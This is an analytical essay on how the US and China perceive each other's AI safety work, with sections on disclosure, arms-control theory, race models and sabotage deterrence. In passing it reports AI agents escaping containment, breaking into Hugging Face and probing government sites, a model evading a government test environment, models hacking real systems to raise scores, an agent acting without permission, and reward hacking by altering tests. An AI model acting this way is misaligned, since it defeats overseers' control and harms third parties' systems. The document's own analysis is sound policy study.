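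### Safety work that looks like capability

To find out whether a model is dangerous, engineers have to try to make it do dangerous things. If the model succeeds, the company's safety notice also reveals what the model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused some internal work, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI explained that a model at that level could carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

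An American safety researcher might notice mainly that the company had slowed down, while a Chinese security official would have good reason to notice the cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos, one of the two models in Minister Chen Yixin's warning, was received similarly. Anthropic assessed the model in April 2026 and reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Chen's concern was reasonable, since the report was evidence both that Anthropic tested its model and that the model could do serious damage.

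Other safety methods make a model better at its job. One of Concordia AI's October topics was how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in training without doing its task. A coding agent might alter a test instead of fixing the program. Stopping this makes the agent less deceptive, but it also makes it a better programmer that more customers will pay for. Concordia AI lists the work under safety, but an American analyst comparing the two countries' products would probably list it under capability.

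An analyst could correctly describe work that makes an AI system more reliable as either safety or competition, and the engineers doing it may not have separate reasons for each. A state can easily underestimate its rival's safety effort, because the parts that pay for themselves look like ordinary competition. It can also overestimate its own, if its companies describe every improvement in reliability as safety work.

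### Open weights

Chinese developers defend publishing their models' weights partly as a safety measure, because outside security teams can then inspect a model, change it and use it for defense. Hugging Face, an American site that hosts AI models, gave them a good example in July 2026, after OpenAI's escaped agents broke into it. The company said it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because the more restricted American models were less useful.

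Americans often see the same practice, releasing model weights openly, as careless. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* used an evaluation of GLM-5.2 to argue that open models lag far behind on safety. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, opens by describing Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat, and mentions open weights in that description.

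In its new framework, China's TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't repair every copy afterwards. It also criticizes closed models because their makers set the rules alone and outsiders have trouble auditing the models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Beijing may introduce different rules for different levels of risk.

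So far, though, Beijing has let companies release their strongest models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. It also lists benefits to China, including foreign users who may think better of the country for providing their tools. As with American closed models, the policy may be sincere even though it is profitable.

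The two countries' companies are open about different things. Open weights let an American tester examine a finished Chinese model, but they reveal little about how the developer monitored training or what it does with stronger models it hasn't released. American safety frameworks describe some of these procedures, but a Chinese reader can't examine the models' weights to see whether the procedures worked. Each side can therefore truthfully say that it is more transparent than the other and that the other is hiding something.

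Testing a finished model can also mislead. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. That is good evidence that the model could evade controls, as American models had, but it doesn't show whether the company's engineers had looked for this behavior or what they did when they learned of it.

### When silence earns a low grade

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index illustrates many of these problems. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. All three failed the risk assessment category, in which the institute wrote that they offered little or nothing to assess.

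The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The experts disagreed about how to treat a lack of evidence when assessing how companies govern themselves. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and France's Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported a case of retaliation against a whistleblower at those companies.

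How much a company's silence reveals depends on how likely it would be to speak. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and that a company which doesn't test publishes nothing. If companies that do test publish their results 90 percent of the time, as might be true in the United States, then the probability that a silent company tests is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09

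If they publish only 30 percent of the time, because they answer to a regulator instead of the public, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

A reviewer who applies the American figure to a Chinese company will be far too sure that it does no testing. In the second case, silence is only weak evidence that the company does no testing, since 0.41 is only slightly below 0.5.

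The institute tried to prevent this mistake. It gave the experts an explanation of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven, Yi Zeng, directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. It also sent every company a survey. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer, nor did xAI or Mistral. But Z.ai did answer and scored almost the same as Alibaba Cloud, so failure to answer doesn't fully explain the Chinese companies' grades. Either Z.ai's answers contained little, or the experts wanted something a survey couldn't supply, such as a published safety framework.

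The category for current harms relies more on tests of the models themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C-minus in it, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. The category also counts scandals and lawsuits, which hurt Meta, so the comparison isn't purely about testing. Still, these two Chinese companies did much better when reviewers had something other than documents to go on, although DeepSeek, which got a D-minus, did not.

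News stories can easily leave out these qualifications. The Independent reported that in the December 2025 edition American companies had the best marks and "Chinese companies recorded the lowest overall grades". That was accurate, but a reader could take it as a finding about how careful Chinese engineers are. The summer edition's grades divide less clearly by country, because Mistral came last and xAI finished behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) did tell readers that the grades came largely from public material, and named the four companies that had not answered the survey.

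### What readers in each country heard about the pause

Disclosing a safety measure may not show readers in a rival state that a developer is being careful. On September 27, Wu (2026) reported OpenAI's pause for CCTV, China's state broadcaster, under the headline *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* ("After a series of loss-of-control incidents, OpenAI again pauses training of its most advanced models"). The headline puts the failures before the pause, and the story ends with the Hugging Face break-in and the public concern about AI safety that followed. The Beijing News carried the same story under the same headline.

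But Wu also reported the 15-minute alarm, the human review and the new controls OpenAI had added in two separate layers of defense. Two days later, Beijing Business Today reported that OpenAI would not restart the training run and that Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work. It also mentioned a rumor that escaped agents had planted self-copying instructions across the internet, and said OpenAI had not confirmed it. A Chinese reader could learn a good deal about American safety measures from these reports.

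American coverage was at least as harsh. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) added to its headline that the company's "kill switch failed". *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) emphasized that OpenAI's improvements after the Hugging Face break-in had proved insufficient. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* led with the government sites. The Chinese headline is therefore poor evidence of an enemy image, since editors in both countries found the AI's escape more newsworthy than the alarm that worked.

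By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Taken alone, such a count can make a company look more reckless than a less open one. Suppose one company has 20 incidents, notices 19 and publishes them all. Another has 60, notices 30 because its monitoring is poor, and publishes two. The first company would look worse to the public, although the second had three times as many incidents.

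A long list of failures is still not a sign of safety. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, and OpenAI's repairs afterward did not prevent the escape in September. The September disclosure reveals more about the company than the July one does. Hugging Face was running its own investigation of the July break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. In September, the agent had only reached a public chatbot, and OpenAI could probably have said nothing.

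Specialists seem to judge disclosure more kindly than headline writers do. The experts behind the AI Safety Index knew that an Alibaba agent had acted without permission, but they credited the company with handling the incident properly and being more open than its peers about its models' misbehavior. In the new Chinese framework, TC260 describes models that escaped their test environments and broke into real systems to improve their scores. This closely matches what OpenAI had disclosed, yet TC260 attributes it only to "industry reports" and treats it as a problem with AI in general. TC260 was willing to criticize foreign governments, since elsewhere in the framework it accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

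Keeping quiet did not make Chinese companies look careful either. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", he said, according to the Center for American Progress. He may have been right about a long national pause, which people were debating at the time. Twelve days later OpenAI stopped its own training without waiting for a Chinese company to stop too, and Chinese television reported the stop within a week.

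## Why telling a rival about safety work is risky

Governments seldom invite a rival to confirm that their laboratories are careful, even when they want credit for their caution and have nothing to hide, because the visitors would also learn other things while they were there.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a theory of arms control on this problem. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, so rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm. Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why such agreements are rare, can't be the whole explanation, because inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch a cheat. Something must therefore make states unwilling to let those inspectors in.

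### When no level of openness works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and a second may monitor it. The more the first state opens up, the more likely the second is to detect a secret program. But the second state also learns about its rival's bases, weak points and other weapons, which would help it in a war or an arms race.

A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than that, no workable level exists.

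Suppose a state that arms in secret has a 10 percent chance of success in a given period. Success would be worth 60 more to it than being caught, and trying costs 1, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. Keeping the deal is worth 10 more to the state than being caught. It loses that 10 if inspectors detect the attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of losing the 10 is at least one half. If τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, then

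0.1 + 0.9τ ≥ 0.5, so τ ≥ 0.44

The two states can't make a deal if any inspection that detects more than 30 percent of attempts would also expose enough to make an attack attractive. Faster technology makes a deal harder, because if an attempt's chance of success is 15 percent instead of 10, inspectors would have to detect 76 percent of attempts.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no limit to how much inspection it could accept. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

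### Iraq's palaces and Britain's empty cupboard

Historical cases show that governments worry that disclosure will make them less secure. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although Saddam Hussein planned to resume them once sanctions ended. His officials still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programs also ran his personal security, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and Washington was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether agreeing to inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

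Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that fear for the regime might also explain it. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this trade-off the 2003 war would have been avoided, though one case can't establish that. Iraq had successfully hidden weapons programs before, so American officials had reason to be suspicious, but they mistook a frightened government's secrecy for proof of guilt.

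Between the world wars, Britain wanted to hide its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how depleted its stocks of war material were, and the First Lord of the Admiralty later spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British leaders feared that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government whose AI companies do little safety work would have a similar reason to refuse visitors, and to outsiders its refusal would look the same as that of a government with valuable secrets.

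The great powers agreed to limit large warships because spies could see a battleship under construction, so no country had to let inspectors in. They made no such agreement on aircraft or armies.

The trade-off can also ease. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could identify a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence.

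### Why AI is a hard case

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies to see which ones states had managed to control. They looked at how easily a technology's military uses can be distinguished from its civilian ones, and at its "integration", meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also highly integrated, a close look at one thing reveals many others. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

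They place five technologies there, at least for part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and satellites and other spacecraft (since about 1970). The only major agreement covering any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Washington and Moscow tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons against satellites. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it wasn't one. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose information and "create an unacceptable risk".

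Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States nevertheless accept inspectors, because nuclear plants are isolated and inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also recognized that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack.

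Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and controls on military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". This forecast comes from their theory, and no government has yet tried to negotiate and verify a major limit on AI. It also concerns limits on military uses. An inspector checking whether a laboratory monitors its agents would not need to tell military models from civilian ones, because both could escape control. Integration would still be a problem, because the inspector would see how the laboratory trains its models.

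### A warning that speeds up the rival

A company may also volunteer information, as Anthropic did when it announced the software flaws its Mythos model had found. Anthropic limited access to the model and helped defenders repair the flaws, but Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, asks what a competitor can learn from a warning even when every word of it is true. The players are two laboratories rather than two states, and they move in this order:

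1. Laboratory A privately learns how advanced its research is, whether its tests have found a dangerous capability, and what a report would cost to prepare.
2. If A has found a danger, it publishes a verified warning or stays silent. If it has found none, it can only stay silent.
3. Outside defenders respond to a warning, for example by repairing software.
4. Laboratory B sees the warning or the silence, and either keeps to its schedule or brings forward its next research push.

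A's warning proves that the danger exists but includes no test scores. B still learns about A's progress, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. In Ding's numerical example, a laboratory with such a finding has a 70 percent chance of being advanced, compared with 10 percent for one without. The danger makes speeding up riskier for B, but A's probable lead makes catching up more valuable. On balance, B gains from speeding up if it thinks A is more than 60 percent likely to be advanced.

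A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more when a rival speeds up. In the example, it loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't. Suppose a warning is worth 4 to A before subtracting this loss and the burden of reporting, and B accelerates after 60.6 percent of warnings. An advanced laboratory will then warn only if the burden is less than 4 − 3 × 0.606 = 2.18, while a less advanced one will accept up to 3.39. If the burden is 3, only the less advanced laboratory publishes, although both have the same evidence.

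Reporting costs in the example are spread evenly from 0 to 12, so 18.2 percent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, and 28.3 percent of less advanced ones do. B allows for this when it sees a warning. The probability that A is advanced is

(0.7 × 0.182) / (0.7 × 0.182 + 0.3 × 0.283) = 0.60

That leaves B indifferent, so it accelerates only some of the time. If B never accelerated, the probability would be 70 percent and B would gain by accelerating. If B always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that the probability would fall to 44 percent, and accelerating would no longer benefit B. As long as B accelerates after some warnings, advanced laboratories are less likely than others to report the dangers they find.

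### Rewards and confidential reports

A government might try to get more warnings by paying for them. The table shows what happens in Ding's example as the reward rises. Shares are out of the laboratories that have found a danger, and the last column compares accident risk with the risk in a world where nobody can issue warnings.

| Reward | Advanced laboratories that warn | Less advanced laboratories that warn | Warnings after which B accelerates | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
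|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A larger reward persuades more of the advanced laboratories to publish, which would make each warning stronger evidence of progress. B responds by accelerating more often, which deters some of them from publishing until the probability returns to 60 percent. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and still came from the same mix of laboratories would not notice that the race had sped up. In the last row, the reward is so large that B always accelerates, and the warnings do more harm than good.

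In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk if the laboratory gets no reward for publishing them, because a laboratory that gains only from preventing a shared accident publishes only if the warning prevents more danger than it provokes. But publicity is also a reward. If Altman was right about Anthropic's motives, the model doesn't guarantee that the Mythos announcement made people safer, though it may still have done so.

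In the model, it works better if A can instead warn a smaller group of defenders confidentially, without B ever finding out. With a reward of 3.25, B then accelerates after only 8.3 percent of public warnings. If B accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and B would have nothing to gain by reacting to the remaining public warnings. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel, total reporting rises, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

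This solution has a drawback that Ding's model doesn't cover, because a report can't reassure a rival state that never sees it. If a Chinese company describes its safety work only to its regulator, for example, Americans can still assume that the company does none.

### What the result depends on

Ding's result requires that dangerous findings be a strong sign of progress and that B can still contest A's lead. If A were too far ahead to catch, news of its progress would discourage B. Advanced laboratories must also lose more than others when a rival speeds up. The exact shape of the reporting costs matters less. With many possible rivals with different costs, larger rewards make a warning stronger evidence of progress, but by less than if the rivals did not react.

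The risk also depends on B being willing to keep to its schedule without the warning. American and Chinese companies that are already going as fast as their chips allow could not speed up much after a warning. In the model, B gains nothing from learning that A is careful, so Ding can measure what A gives away by warning B but not any trust A earns.

Nobody has shown that a safety warning made a rival state accelerate. Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether the Mythos announcement changed even OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that news of progress makes rivals accelerate, but the examples involve rumors and products rather than warnings. OpenAI said it began a project on the Navier–Stokes equations within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. ChatGPT's success alarmed Chinese leaders, and DeepSeek's success later alarmed Americans.

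### Secrecy also makes restraint harder

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if their competitors paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model of two firms to explain why companies with that preference might still not stop. In the model, each firm profits from being ahead, but more advanced technology brings a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops can't start again.

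If each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither goes past the point where further development would add more risk than profit even if its rival had stopped developing. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see this and stop too. If the rival finds out late, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the risk continues because the rival is still developing. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until there is a disaster. OpenAI took five days to announce its September pause, and a Chinese laboratory might never announce one.

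More transparency doesn't always help. When firms have only moderate trust that a rival is willing to stop at all, faster news of the rival's actions means they lose less by waiting for proof that it has stopped instead of stopping first. A modest improvement in transparency can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have been possible, although a large enough improvement makes it possible again. When trust is very low, both firms always race.

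In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can speed up or slow down. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. Firms that pace themselves advance no faster than safety knowledge does. But each firm's newest models stay hidden until it deploys them, so a firm can race in secret for a while. If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly races at full speed gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

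How much the delay matters depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, firms won't pace themselves, however short the delay. If it is high enough, they can pace themselves at any delay. At intermediate risks, pacing can last only if the delay is below a limit that rises with the risk. With a constant hazard and the profit figures from one of the paper's illustrations, that limit rises from 0.27 to 0.61 units of time as the hazard rises from 0.75 to 0.9. The units are arbitrary, so only the direction of the change is meaningful. Even with a very short delay, both firms may race because each expects the other to.

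Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. They also think their results might apply to the United States and China, but this is a conjecture. Their players want profits, and a government may care more about its security than about its companies' profits.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Real companies publish late and keep some research private. Gan's result is compatible with Ding's because Gan's laboratories share the findings that would have put them ahead, while in Ding's account a rival learns from the warning that it may be behind but gets no help catching up.

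The risk to a government depends on how much a disclosure reveals about its lead. A report that a model can break into well-defended computers reveals a good deal, while news that engineers have stopped a training run usually reveals much less. A rival that hears quickly about the stopped run also has less reason to keep going itself.

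## How belief in a rival's recklessness leads a state to take more risk

A government that has seen little evidence of its rival's caution may decide that hurrying is the safest choice. Its officials may accept that AI could escape control and that less testing makes this more likely. But if they expect the rival to be far more careless, concern for safety can lead them to conclude that rushing their own program is safer than letting the rival win.

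The argument for taking more risk because a rival is reckless can be right, depending on how much more dangerous the rival is and how much haste improves the chance of winning.

### When haste looks safer

Suppose two states compete to build a very powerful AI system, and only the winner's system could cause a catastrophe. One state has a chance w of winning if it is careful, and haste adds g to that chance. If it wins, the risk of catastrophe is c with care and h with haste. It believes the risk is r if the rival wins. By its own estimate, the total risk is

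with care: wc + (1 − w)r

with haste: (w + g)h + (1 − w − g)r

Haste therefore looks safer when

r > [(w + g)h − wc] / g

Suppose w is 0.5, g is 0.2, c is 0.05 and h is 0.10. The threshold is then (0.7 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.05) / 0.2, or 22.5 percent. A state that estimates r at 30 percent will hurry, because it calculates a total risk of 16 percent with haste and 17.5 percent with care.

Suppose the rival reasons the same way and the two are in fact equally careful. If both hurry, each still wins half the time, so neither gains.

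| Who hurries | Risk as this state sees it | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.5% | 5% |
| Only this state | 16% | 8.5% |
| Only the rival | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| Both | 20% | 10% |

Hurrying looks safer to this state whatever the rival does. Both states therefore hurry, and the real risk doubles from 5 to 10 percent. Even by their own mistaken estimates, the risk rises from 17.5 to 20 percent. The estimates in the middle column form a Prisoner's Dilemma only because each state has a false belief about the other. If both knew the real risks, shown in the last column, each would be safer being careful even if the other hurried.

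The threshold can also be written as h + w(h − c)/g, so it is higher than h if haste adds any risk. To justify haste on safety grounds, a state must show that its rival is more dangerous than its own laboratories would be in a hurry, by a margin that grows with w. Showing that the rival is careless isn't enough. A leading state that has an 80 percent chance of winning and could add only 10 points by hurrying would need to put r above 50 percent. A state that has a 20 percent chance and could add 20 points would need to put r above only 15 percent. The argument for haste is therefore more tempting to the state that is behind.

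This is only an illustration with invented numbers. It leaves out everything a state might want from AI besides avoiding catastrophe. It assumes that the race has one winner and that the loser then stops, though a careless loser might finish its own system a few months later and cause the catastrophe anyway. It also ignores war, negotiation and the possibility that one state's haste makes the other less careful.

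### When losing counts as a catastrophe

If officials think a rival with superintelligence would dominate their country, they may treat its victory as a catastrophe even if it keeps its AI under control. In the example, r is then 100 percent, and the state would choose haste as long as h was below about 32 percent, however careful it believed the rival to be.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives a similar example, in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that, if it holds back, China will build superintelligence, which would mean either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will go ahead, even though this means accepting a 10 percent risk to human survival.

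In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare such reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

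*The Manhattan Trap* also finds a problem with the case for racing. Superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if AI improved too fast for anyone else to keep up, but that speed would leave engineers very little time to develop ways of controlling it. People who expect the largest prize for winning should therefore expect haste to be especially dangerous, so in the example they can't raise the value of winning without also raising h above 10 percent.

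*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, extends its game models to include growing risks, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation between rivals. But each side has to believe that its own laboratories could cause a disaster. If each fears only the other's laboratories, the same danger becomes a reason to race.

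### A race in which nobody is mistaken

Rivals can also cut back on safety without misjudging each other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this with a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends that model.

Each team in the model has a capability, which is how fast it could develop AI without any precautions. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be for a team compared with a disaster. At 1 the two outcomes are equally bad, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

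If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.25, which leaves a 75 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a little under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only (1 − 0.8) × 0.5, or 0.1. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until overtaking no longer benefits the second team.

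More information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could each be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 75 percent if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is 83 percent. Teams that discover they are nearly level drop almost all their precautions, because even a little extra care would lose them the race. Teams that discover a wide gap can be more careful, but not by enough to offset the added risk. Halving enmity lowers the two figures to 50 and 67 percent.

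This result concerns information about who is ahead. It is sometimes a reason to doubt the value of openness between rivals, but it doesn't show that learning of a rival's careful testing would be dangerous for a state. In the model, each team can already work out how much safety the other will choose, so neither learns anything surprising about the other's caution. The result fits better with the finding that a laboratory's safety warning can speed up a rival by revealing how advanced the laboratory is.

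Bova and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by having firms promise part of any enormous profits to good causes. A firm that values those causes loses less when its rival wins, so both firms can take more safety precautions. Governments would find this harder because they can't share military power as easily as companies can share profits.

### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to such incentives. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each played a company racing one other player to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player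 who had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

Unsafe also paid better in every round, whatever the other player did. But it exposed the winner to a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game. Depending on the group, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk of a setback, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference. A person's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices.

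The other player's behavior seemed to matter more. In the main analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Someone who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe would then choose it about 65 to 70 percent of the time.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but in another the effect wasn't statistically significant. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players with larger leads chose Unsafe slightly more often. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis. In the model they had planned, the effects of the opponent's last move and of being behind both narrowly missed statistical significance.

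Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. With strong competition between strategies, always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it was to start Safe and then copy the opponent. Two players who start Safe and copy each other never choose Unsafe, but if one wrongly thought the other had chosen Unsafe, that player could start a run of retaliation.

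The experiment couldn't test that mistake because players saw exactly what their opponents had done, whereas governments often have to guess how much risk a rival is taking. The setback also harmed only the winner, while an AI that escaped control could harm both sides. People playing for £2 have little in common with security officials, though both may dislike losing to someone who cuts corners.

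In a board game called Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. If real companies did this, a government could sincerely but wrongly believe that its own side was the careful one. In the game, governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI, an option that the models of racing leave out. Such games are better evidence of what people find plausible than of what governments would do.

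### Stopping the rival instead of beating it

A state that fears a reckless rival could try to sabotage that rival's AI program. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already exists and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, rivals have a reason to disable a state's bid for AI dominance because the state could dominate them if it keeps control of a very powerful AI, and the AI would endanger everyone if the state loses control.

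The methods they describe escalate in stages. States would start with spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training or weights, then launch open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supplies. Missiles and wider hostilities would come last. As a precedent for preventive attack, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter governments from racing, and so to reduce the risk of losing control.

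For this to work well, each side has to judge the other's projects accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". That belief could be mistaken and still lead to sabotage. In the example, a state that puts r at 30 percent sees a total risk of 17.5 percent if it is careful. Suppose an attack would end the rival's program but had a 10 percent chance of starting a catastrophic war. The state would then calculate a risk of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5 percent, and would rather attack than either be careful or rush. If the rival was really as careful as the attacker, the attack would have raised the risk from 5 percent to 14.5 percent.

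Secret sabotage is also dangerous because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. Engineers could blame a rival for an ordinary fault, or miss damage that made their model harder to control. To reduce such mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on the steps of escalation and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a project complied with agreed limits.

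Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the ones before it hold:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, either because Washington would dominate it or because the AI would escape control (about 70 percent).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
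- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these together gives about a 25 percent chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI by six months or more. The figures are one analyst's judgment, but the breakdown shows where the theory could fail. Chinese leaders may doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence at all. No single event would clearly mark when to attack. China may also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, and so have little reason to risk a war.

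Delaney also mentions that Washington could back down while saying it was slowing for its own safety reasons. That might make backing down easier, but it would give Beijing another reason to doubt American safety announcements.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but officials less careful about losing control of AI. They think war would still be a danger if one side had clear evidence that the other's AI was improving itself very rapidly.

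### The race story and the case for a lead

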